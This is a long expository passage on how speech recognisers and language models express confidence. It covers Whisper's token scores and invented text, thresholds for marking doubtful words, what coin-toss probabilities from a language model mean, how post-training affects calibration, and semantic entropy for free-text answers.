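Most current recognisers are end-to-end, meaning a single network learns the whole task from recordings paired with transcripts. OpenAI's widely used open model Whisper follows a common design in which one half of the network converts the audio into lists of numbers, and the other half predicts the transcript token by token from those numbers and the text so far. Each token probability estimates how often a transcriber would write that token next, given similar audio and the same preceding words.

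The network still learns which phrases are common. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, call this knowledge its internal language model, and describe ways for developers to estimate it and divide it out when they move a recogniser to a new subject. In the example, the final odds for "recognise speech" are six to one and the prior odds are nine to one. Dividing the final odds by the prior odds gives two to three, the odds that the sound alone supported. A user who sees only 0.86 can't do this calculation, so they can't tell whether the recording was clear or the phrase was merely expected. The older design had both numbers and could have shown them to the user.

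An error early in a phrase can also raise the probability of later wrong words. Once the transcript reads "wreck a nice", "beach" fits both the sound and the preceding words, so it might score 0.95 even if the speaker said "recognise speech".

Developers also have to turn token probabilities into word scores. If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40, the mean is 0.68, the minimum is 0.40 and the product is 0.38. An app that marks words below 0.5 would mark this one if it used the minimum or the product, but not if it used the mean. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) uses the mean, but *Pisets* (2026), which describes a transcriber for lectures and interviews, reports that the minimum and the product worked better.

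A token's score can be too low as well as too high. Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and then picks the one with the best total score. The winner may include a token that ranked second at its position, and a second-ranked token can't have a probability above one half, however well the rest of the sentence supports it. Jia and Van hamme trained a very small add-on network that uses each token's rank and the scores around it. On clean audiobook recordings, it cut the expected calibration error of the token scores from 1.75% to 0.30%, and the error in the worst bin from 20.0% to 4.5%.

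### Confident errors and invented text

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a version of Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 levels of added noise. Its scores stayed reasonably well calibrated in light and moderate noise. When the noise was between about 3 and 60 times as powerful as the speech, 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but scored above 0.7. A correction that raised the temperature only for suspicious tokens reduced this to 6.6%, but it barely improved how well the scores separated right tokens from wrong ones. At the threshold where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected, both shares were 28.8% with the original scores and 27.8% with the corrected ones.

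Wrong words are also hard to detect in ordinary meetings. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) tested recognition from microphones placed away from the speakers in *Ask, Don't Guess*. They set each detector's threshold so that 70% of the tokens it flagged were wrong. At that setting, flagging tokens by entropy caught only 4.0% of the wrong tokens in one collection of meetings and 6.3% in another. A separate network, trained to predict which words would change if the audio were cleaner, caught 32.5% and 39.4%. This network uses the recogniser's internal numbers as well as its output probabilities, so the outputs alone seem to lack much of the useful evidence.

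A speech recogniser can produce words when nobody is speaking. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 clips without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" accounted for about 35% of these outputs, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) got words from the same version of the model on 26 of 42 clips of quiet room noise and on 97% of 600 music clips.

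Bayes' rule helps to explain this. If the sound fits every phrase equally badly, only the prior separates them, so the phrase with the highest prior probability is chosen. Zolkepli gives a similar account of Whisper, in which the half that writes the text keeps producing fluent sentences when the audio offers little evidence. Training a recogniser to write nothing for noise can make it miss real speech. One retrained version wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli got better results by adding training recordings in which human-like synthetic voices say the commonly invented phrases. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

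Zolkepli cites work by Koenecke and colleagues (2024), who ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses.

Whisper's own warning signals miss most inventions of this kind. It computes an average log-probability, a measure of repetition and a probability that the clip contains no speech. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on all three. Its F1 score, which combines the share of inventions found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 23.6%. Detectors using the network's internal states scored above 60%. Recognisers built on general language models can also translate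 speech without being asked, or carry out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it (*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, 2026).

### Choosing a threshold

An app that underlines doubtful words needs a cut-off score. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 words, of which 60 are wrong:

| Mark words scoring below | Words marked | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
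|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 15 | 12 | 48 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 180 | 45 | 15 | 135 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.99 finds 15 more errors but adds 120 marks, so the user checks eight more words for each extra error found. At five seconds a word, checking all 120 takes ten minutes. That may be worth it for a medical record, but hardly for lecture notes. At 0.99, only one in seven correct words is marked, but correct words so outnumber errors that three in four marks are on correct words.

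If the scores are calibrated, checking a word is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong, times the harm of a missed error, exceeds the effort of the check. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as having to check a word, the app should mark every word scoring below 0.95. Even with calibrated scores, some wrong words can score higher than some right ones.

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) measured that overlap for nine recognisers, including Whisper and services from Amazon and Google. Ninety three-minute English recordings gave 394,348 pairs of spoken and transcribed words. Average confidence was a fair guide to the quality of a whole transcript, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.88 in absolute value. For single words, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.27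 to 0.54.

The researchers then used the correct text to choose the best threshold for each transcript. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the marked words were actually wrong, depending on the recogniser, and the marks covered between 36% and 64% of the errors. The average best threshold ranged from 0.55 for one service to 0.94 for another, and the best threshold also varied between transcripts from the same service. A real app has to set its threshold without the correct text, so it would probably do worse. The figures also leave out 7,489 words that the recognisers skipped, because a missing word has no score and can't be underlined.

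### What users gained from the marks

Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts while the recordings played. Each person worked once without marks, once with a balanced threshold and once with a high one.

| | No marks | Balanced threshold (0.70 to 0.88) | High threshold (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words marked | none | about 4% | 13% to 21% |
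| Average reduction in word error rate | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Usefulness of marks, out of 7 | not rated | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The differences in errors removed were not significant. The balanced marks did attract attention, since people were more likely to edit marked words than unmarked ones, but this didn't lead to better transcripts. With the high threshold, people were not significantly more likely to edit marked words. In optional comments, ten people called the marks irritating and seven said they ignored them after a while. However, participants couldn't replay the audio, and marks are most useful for showing people where to listen again. The result is therefore strong evidence against marks in live correction, but weaker evidence against them in careful editing.

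Deaf students have a different reason to want marks. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues, 2025) describes Sinhala captions that appear in a pair of glasses during lessons. In early interviews, one student said that knowing which words were doubtful would let them lip-read those instead. The researchers then showed 24 students captions in which words with a confidence score below 0.995 were in italics, in bold, with an emoticon, with a red squiggly underline, or unmarked. Students ranked the red underline first and rated it the clearest, at 4.2 out of 5, though they found it more distracting than no mark. This part of the study recorded opinions and did not test whether the marks helped anyone understand the lesson. Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier work in which deaf and hard-of-hearing readers were keen on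 highlighting the words most likely to be right, but found it neither useful nor disruptive after trying it.

*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025) tested ways to mark doubtful results by sound, for people who can't look at a screen. The 48 participants, all sighted, each spoke 40 sentences, heard a synthetic voice read back Google's transcript, and judged whether it contained an error. They were right 85% of the time when the voice slowed down only for results with confidence below 0.93. This was significantly better than the 76% when every result was slow, but not significantly better than the 80% at normal speed. A beep before doubtful results gave 79%. Selective slowing added 7% to the time per sentence compared with normal speed.

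The signal applied to a whole sentence, and participants knew what they had said, which makes the task easier than finding a wrong word in someone else's speech. In a pilot with 12 people, the 0.93 threshold had flagged 85% of the results with errors and 25% of those without. Across all versions, participants still located only 49% of the errors, and only 2% of the extra words that the recogniser had inserted.

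### Alternative transcripts and the recording

A mark under "recognise speech" shows that the phrase is doubtful but not what the speaker might have said instead. Beam search already produces a ranked list of complete transcripts, so an app could instead offer "wreck a nice beach" as a second choice. Someone who remembers the meeting could then pick the right phrase at once. Unlike a mark on a single word, a list can also reveal a word the recogniser skipped, if one of the alternatives includes it.

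Lists of alternatives take longer to read, and the entries may differ only in small words. All the entries also come from the same network and the same audio. If the network's learned language patterns led it to discard the right phrase early in the search, that phrase won't be on the list, and if the audio is silent, every entry may be made up. Having a language model choose among the alternatives doesn't solve this. Parashar and colleagues point out that such a correction uses knowledge of language but no new evidence from the sound. Their system asks the speaker to repeat the doubtful stretch, which reduced word errors by up to 24%.

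Ha, Lim and colleagues (2024) combined both displays with the recording in *Confides*, a tool for intelligence analysts. It underlines each word with a strength that depends on its confidence, offers alternative words, and plays any segment at a click. They illustrate it with secret recordings from the Nixon White House about two pandas that China gave to the United States. A search finds "pandas" with a confidence of 52%, near the puzzling "pan" and "panther". The analyst plays the segment, hears that these should also be "pandas", and corrects them. They did not test the tool with users, so it is still unknown whether marks, lists or both work best when people can listen again.

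A user can check a doubtful word against the recording without knowing how the network arrived at it, but some recordings are too unclear to settle the question. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), trained listeners looked for invented text in difficult clips from company earnings calls. Two listeners usually agreed, but a third who reviewed the clips still marked 14% as inaudible. Even a clear recording settles only what someone said. In the panda example, the analyst takes "April 1st" as the date the pandas would arrive, but its 100% confidence score applies to the words on the tape, not to whether the date is correct. Someone who asks a general language model for the date often has no recording to replay and has to find separate evidence for the answer.

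## A coin toss put to a language model

A coin toss shows what a language model's probabilities refer to more clearly than a question about a date does, because anyone can work out the odds. Suppose someone tells a general language model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, asks how the next toss will land, and reads off the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". The right value for "heads" could be 0.7, 0.8 or 1, depending on what the number describes.

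### Three distributions for one coin

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three distributions that researchers often treat as one:

- The completion distribution is how often each continuation follows such a prompt in people's writing. If people write "heads" in 80% of sentences about a toss like this, the value is 0.8.
- The event distribution is how often each outcome happens in the world. For this coin, the value is 0.7.
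- The response distribution is how often a model should give each answer if its only aim is to be right. Heads is the best guess on every toss, so the value is 1.

All three are about outcomes, but a language model gives probabilities to texts, and many texts can report the same outcome. Wagner and Abend connect the two by adding up the probabilities of every text that refers to the same event:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{w\,:\,\phi(w)=y} p(w \mid x)$$

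Here $x$ is the prompt, $w$ is a complete text the model could write after it, and $\phi(w)$ is the event the text refers to. Suppose the possible answers are "Heads" (0.30), "It landed on heads" (0.30), "Tails" (0.20), "It landed on tails" (0.05) and "I couldn't see" (0.15). The formula gives 0.60 for heads and 0.25 for tails, so heads has 71% of the probability on answers that name an outcome. Comparing only the one-word answers would give heads 60%.

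The full sum has infinitely many terms, so experimenters usually ask for a single word or number. Even a number can be written in several ways. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for random numbers and added the probabilities of each number with and without a space in front. Ansari also multiplied by the probability that the model stops after the number, because "1" could be the start of "17". Free-text answers to factual questions require a separate method for deciding which texts mean the same thing.

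Adding up the wordings removes the effect of phrasing, but the total could still match any of the three distributions.

### The best guess and the true odds

Someone who always calls heads is right on 70% of tosses. Someone who calls heads at random on 70% of tosses is right when the call and the coin are both heads (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both tails (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which comes to 58%. If $q$ is the share of calls that are heads, accuracy is

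$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

Accuracy rises steadily with $q$, so always predicting heads gives the highest accuracy. As with the hundred scribbles, cross-entropy is lowest at the true frequency, here 0.7. A model that put all its probability on heads would get an infinite penalty the first time the coin landed tails.

The random caller is also perfectly calibrated. When it calls heads, its confidence is 0.7 and it is right 70% of the time. When it calls tails, its confidence is 0.3 and it is right 30% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 1 is right more often, but its confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

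### How training and prompts favour one meaning

A base model learns from text, so its probabilities move towards the completion distribution. This matches the event distribution only if writers report events accurately and in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Suppose 95 of every 100 bananas are yellow and 5 are green, and writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 80% of the green ones. Green then accounts for about two thirds of the mentions, so a base model could learn this text perfectly and still greatly overestimate how many bananas are green.

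Post-training moves a model towards the response distribution, both through example answers from people or programs trying to answer well and through rewards. Suppose a correct call of the coin earns a reward of 1 and a wrong call earns 0. "Heads" then earns 0.7 on average and "tails" 0.3. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. With the common form of this penalty, the best distribution is found by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the average reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and rescaling the results to sum to one. If the starting probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, a weight of 1 raises the probability of "heads" only to 0.78, while a weight of 0.1 raises it to 0.99.

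The right output probability also depends on the prompt. Wagner and Abend compare the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with a question about which word is most likely to come next. If "are" follows in 60% of such sentences, a model continuing the sentence should give "are" a probability of 0.6. A model answering the question should give it nearly 1, because "are" is the most likely word.

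| Distribution | Value for "heads" | Training that favours it | Prompt that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Its share in similar writing | Predicting ordinary text | An unfinished sentence |
| Response | 1 | Example answers and rewards | A question about the next toss |
| Event | 0.7 | Faithful reports of observed outcomes, or training to answer instructions | A request to state the odds |

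### Coins, dice and cards

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave two chatbots, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", and told them to reply only with the result. They ran each prompt five times and averaged the probability of the answer given. Then they repeated the test with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" in the prompt. The arrows in this table show the change:

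| Request | True probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.50 | 1.0 → 0.999 | 1.0 → 0.998 |
| Die | 0.17 | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.59 |
| Playing card | 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.99 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.03 | 0.66 → 0.20 | 0.98 → 0.40 |

Both models answered "heads" every time. Heads is a possible outcome, and in conversation both models gave the correct odds. If an app displayed "heads, 99.9%", the number would be how reliably the model gives that reply, but a user could easily mistake it for the coin's chance of landing heads.

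The aim of predicting well doesn't explain these results, because any way of calling a fair coin is right half the time. "Flip a coin" is also a request for a random outcome, so an even split would be correct. The bias towards heads may come from the training text. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models often start with biased expectations about coins, and Wagner and Abend attribute the bias to how often "heads" appears in training data. But a bias in the text would be unlikely to produce a probability of 0.999.

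### Choosing with stated odds

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. In 200 separate calls, it gave the 70% answer every time. When they swapped the percentages, the model switched to the other answer. It evidently used the percentages to identify the more likely answer, but didn't vary its answers to match them.

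Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some tasks, the logits of the top two answers differed by more than 14. Softmax turns a gap of 0.85 into a 70/30 split, so a gap of 14 would need a temperature of nearly 17 to produce the same split. The maximum OpenAI allows is 2.

Newer models do the same. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, from 1% to 99%. When the odds were uneven, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Nobody could therefore tell from these three models' answers whether the likelier letter had a two-to-one chance or a 99% chance.

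With even odds, Gemini chose one of the letters 35% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 67% of the time when it came second. Its overall rate of 51% looks like a fair coin only because these opposite biases nearly cancel out.

Post-training seems to be much of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on five tasks of this kind. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the target one. A model that always chose heads for the 70% coin would score 0.30. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the OLMo-2 family, it grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further training on material other than instructions, mostly code, did not increase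 the distance. There were exceptions on individual tasks. For example, the post-trained Llama came closer to a 70/30 split than its base model did.

### The preference for 7

Post-trained models also concentrate on a few answers when asked for a random number. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) collected 1,500 numbers between 0 and 10 from each of several versions of Llama-3.1. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform, though they slightly favored 7. The post-trained versions strongly favored 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls. For numbers from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

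These studies counted answers, but Ansari computed the probabilities directly. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model's distribution was further from uniform. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of about 0.03, close to the correct 1/30, while the post-trained version gave it 0.9996.

People favour 7 too, but much less strongly. Ansari cites psychological studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people named 7 when asked for a digit. A model that matched how often people choose each digit would give 7 about 28% of the time, so 97% looks more like a prediction of the most typical human answer. This explanation works less well for larger ranges. For numbers between 1 and 30, some post-trained models favoured 17 and others 14, 15, 23 or 25, and one base model's preferred number changed from 17 to 15 after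 post-training.

Ansari's post-trained models also avoided round numbers, as people tend to. When choosing a number between 1 and 100, they almost never gave multiples of ten, while the base models gave them about as often as chance would. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of ten were the least popular choices.

### Miscalibration depends on the target

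Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat the failure to follow stated odds as one of four kinds of miscalibration. In each kind, something the model produces fails to match a target:

| Kind | What the model produces | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Repeated random choices | The odds in the prompt | Always heads for a 70% coin |
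| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is correct | A confident wrong count of the Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The range of its answers | The range of valid answers | Stories that repeat the same stereotypes |
| Metacognitive | Its estimate of its own ability | Its actual success | Nearly 1,000 tokens spent on 2 + 3 |

They offer the scheme as a way to diagnose failures and don't claim that all four have one cause. For the coin, the difficult step is choosing the target. "Choose heads with probability 0.7" sets a target of 0.7. "This coin lands heads 70% of the time; how will it land?" gives the same odds but calls for a prediction. A model that always answers "heads" does that task as well as possible. *BayesBench* (2026) tells models that they are "predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias" and uses the probability of "heads" as an estimate of that bias.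 If a model treated the task as prediction, its probability of "heads" would move towards 0 or 1 as evidence built up, even if it had estimated the bias correctly.

Wagner and Abend conclude that much of the published evidence of poor calibration is unsurprising, because a model meant to answer correctly should give its best answer at a rate higher than its confidence in it. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, argue instead that a model's probabilities should match the odds its prompt describes. A model can meet both aims. It could give heads a probability of 0.7 and leave a separate step to pick the most probable answer. That answer would be right 70% of the time, and users could still see the odds. Post-training loses the odds because it builds the choice into the probabilities.

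Classifiers normally keep the probability separate from the choice of answer. A network trained on recorded tosses of this coin would give "heads" a probability of about 0.7, and a separate step would pick the answer. A classifier's labels also fix in advance which event each probability refers to. For the skin-lesion classifier, "melanoma" always means the recorded diagnosis, and there are no alternative wordings whose probabilities need adding up. Each training image has a label even when the diagnosis is obvious, so ordinary moles are recorded, whereas writers often don't mention that a banana is yellow. The developers' choice of images can still distort the frequencies, but the correction for a clinic's mix of diagnoses can fix that.

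### Whether better prompts recover the odds

A more careful prompt may not bring out the event distribution, even if it replaces the question with a story whose narrator knows what happened. Lovering and colleagues used unfinished sentences, such as one in which Billy reaches into a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles and grabs one of a certain colour. A narrator who reported the draws accurately would say red 15% of the time. Even the best models they tested matched such odds poorly, and their probabilities shifted with the choice, order and frequency of the words.

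Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one random choice at a time. Some included worked examples, warned the model about its bias or told it to reason step by step. The average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52 for all eight. Foster found that reasoning could increase the error. The open model Qwen3.8 27B missed the requested probabilities by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered at once and 18.4 points when it reasoned first.

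Examples of actual tosses help more. Gupta and colleagues found that a run of tosses in the prompt influenced models more than a statement of the coin's bias did, and that the models updated roughly according to Bayes' rule. But this method needs a record of tosses, and a user with a long enough record could estimate the bias by counting the heads.

Asking for many tosses in one reply also brings the frequencies closer to the intended odds. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that sequences of 30 simulated tosses matched a coin's bias much better than token probabilities did. But tosses can have the right total without being random. When Foster showed the open model Gemma 4 its earlier choices and asked for even odds, all 48 of its sequences of ten contained exactly five of each letter. If the choices were random, about 12 of the 48 would. Similarly,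 West and Potts found that lists of ten numbers from post-trained models most often contained no repeats, while truly random lists most often contain three.

An outside source of randomness largely solves the problem of choosing. With a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, Claude Haiku 5.5's average error in Foster's test fell from 16.8 points to 2.1, about what chance alone would produce. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can also work through a random-number algorithm in writing, though this takes a lot of computation. Neither method makes the token probabilities easier to interpret. If the rule is to answer "heads" for any number below 0.7 and the tool returns 0.41, "heads" is the only correct next word, and its probability should be close to 1.

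Asking a model directly for the odds gives the most accurate result. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution instead of choosing from it, the average distance from the target was only 0.03. Wagner and Abend consider a direct report the only common method meant to give event probabilities. However, a model that has just read "70%" in its prompt only has to repeat it. The stated figure is also generated text, trained and prompted differently from a single choice, so it need not match the token probabilities.

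Survey answers are a harder test because the prompt doesn't contain the result. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and asked GPT-4o what share of people chose each of five answers. The average distance from the real results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the model answered as 100 simulated people. On the 25 questions where the model's direct estimates were worst, the distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated answers. Asking directly therefore recovers some knowledge that single answers don't show, but the model still puts an average of 22% of the probability on the wrong answers. Without a survey to compare with, nobody can know how large the error is.

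## A factual question answered in free text

Factual questions are easier to check than coin tosses because most have one accepted answer, while the right probability for a toss depends on whether the number should describe people's writing, the coin itself or the best guess. But, as with the coin, a model can word one answer in many ways, which splits the probability among the wordings. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and much of the early evidence comes from them.

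### One letter as the whole answer

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, lists four cities labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The next token should be a letter, which is the whole answer. Researchers take the probabilities of the four letters, rescale them to add up to one, and treat the largest as the model's confidence. A language model used this way resembles the lesion classifier, except that "B" stands for something different in each question.

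Base models did well on this test. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which Nakkiran and colleagues cite, found that calibration improved as base models grew and that training on human ratings often harmed it. The best-known figures are from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026). On part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

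*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same kind of test on three newer families of open models. The last column of this table gives the share of questions that each post-trained model got wrong, which is also the calibration error it would have if it always gave its chosen letter a probability of 1.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Share wrong, post-trained |
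|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Post-training made all six models more accurate and worse calibrated. The Gemma and Qwen3 models have calibration errors close to the values in the last column, so they must have given most of their chosen letters a probability near 1. In both families, the larger model has the smaller calibration error mainly because it gets more questions right. Without the conversational format that chatbots use, post-training raised the calibration error by 13.1 percentage points on average. The format added another 2.7 points.

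*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examines the shape of the probability distributions in up to 20 open models. Many post-trained models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. The researchers distinguish this collapse from ordinary overconfidence. A higher temperature can correct a model that gives 95% to its safer answers and 85% to its riskier ones, but it can't separate answers that all score the same. Among models that reason in writing before choosing a letter, the final probabilities collapsed in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

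Nakkiran and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh found that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are miscalibrated but still predict which answers are correct. An answer that a post-trained model gives 99% may therefore be more likely to be correct than one it gives 90%, even if neither figure matches how often the model is right.

Outsiders can't repeat these tests on many of the strongest current models. According to *JEV versus LLMs*, Anthropic does not report token probabilities, and other closed services report only some of them or none.

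### Many wordings of one answer

Now suppose the prompt offers no list of cities, and the model's possible answers are "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.2), "Lyon" (0.2) and "Rome" (0.1). The first two strings give the same answer, so their probabilities can be added. The model's semantic confidence in Paris is therefore 0.7, although the most probable single string has a probability of only 0.5.

Grouping also lowers the entropy. With natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the entropy of the four strings is

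$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.2\ln 0.2+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 1.22$$

and the entropy of the three meanings is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.80$$

The 0.42-nat difference comes entirely from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which doesn't matter to someone who wants to know the capital.

The grouped total can also change less than its parts when a prompt is reworded. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gives the example of a model assessing a patient. With one prompt, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt without changing its information changes these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase is now different, but the total for urgent care is still 0.60. Dixon warns that this is a probability of certain words. It becomes an estimate of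 the patient's condition only after comparison with other cases, which lowers it to 0.51 in this example.

### Estimating meanings from samples

Nobody can list every string a model might write, so researchers estimate the probabilities of meanings from a sample. The best-known procedure comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

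1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random draws at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups. A second language model judges whether two answers imply each other, given the question. An answer joins a group if the implication holds in both directions between it and the group's first member. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to add up to one, and compute their entropy. The result is the semantic entropy.

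If a service hides its token probabilities, the number of answers in each group can replace the totals. Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked about as well. But counts from ten samples are rough. If the model's true probability for Paris is 0.7, about three in ten batches will contain five or fewer Paris answers, or nine or more.

The method is meant to detect what the researchers call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Someone who reads one fluent reply has no reason to doubt the last letter. Comparing several replies shows that this letter needs checking, but not why it varies.

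Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the strings. A classifier trained on the model's internal numbers scored 0.687, and it did worse on types of questions it had not seen in training.

The procedure needs an extra step for longer texts. If a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may switch from the person's family to their profession, and that change does not show whether either fact is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy on new answers to those questions.

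Semantic confidence is the probability of the most common answer, while semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. A model whose answers split 60/40 and one whose answers split 60/10/10/10/10 both have a semantic confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23 nats. Entropy can rank questions from least to most doubtful, but only confidence is a probability that researchers can compare with how often the answers are right.

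That probability applies only to the most common meaning. If an app showed one random draw from the Paris example, it would show "Lyon" or "Rome" three times in ten, and a "70%" label beside either would be badly wrong. The app would have to show the most common answer or label each answer with its own share.

### Why next-token training can calibrate meanings

A base model is trained to predict tokens, with no explicit objective for meaning or correctness. Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless found that base models' semantic confidence is often well calibrated, and they proposed an explanation.

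The theory starts with a collapsing function, a rule that assigns every possible answer to one of a limited number of classes. For example, the rule could put "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the same class, but the theory allows any rule. The rule also assigns the reference answer to a class. A model is calibrated for that rule if, among questions where its top class has a probability of 70%, the reference answer falls in that class 70% of the time.

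The explanation builds on the result from Błasiok and colleagues that a network is well calibrated when no simple correction would lower its loss by much. Suppose that, over many questions, the top meaning has a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. The correction multiplies the probability of every wording of that meaning by the same factor, then rescales:

$$p'(z)\propto\begin{cases}p(z)\,e^{\tau} & \text{if } z \text{ has the top meaning}\\ p(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

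Here $z$ is a complete answer, and $\tau$ can depend on the model's confidence. A factor $e^{\tau}$ of about 0.64 changes the four probabilities in the Paris example to 0.43, 0.17, 0.27 and 0.13, which gives Paris a total of 0.6. The relative shares of "Paris" and "It's Paris" stay the same, so only the split between the top meaning and everything else affects the change in loss. Over these questions, the loss falls from 0.696 to 0.673 per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated for a collapsing function exactly when no correction of this form would lower its loss.

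As with the digit network, the next step assumes that training has already found any correction the model can easily learn. Weaker versions of this claim have been proved, but the full claim has not.

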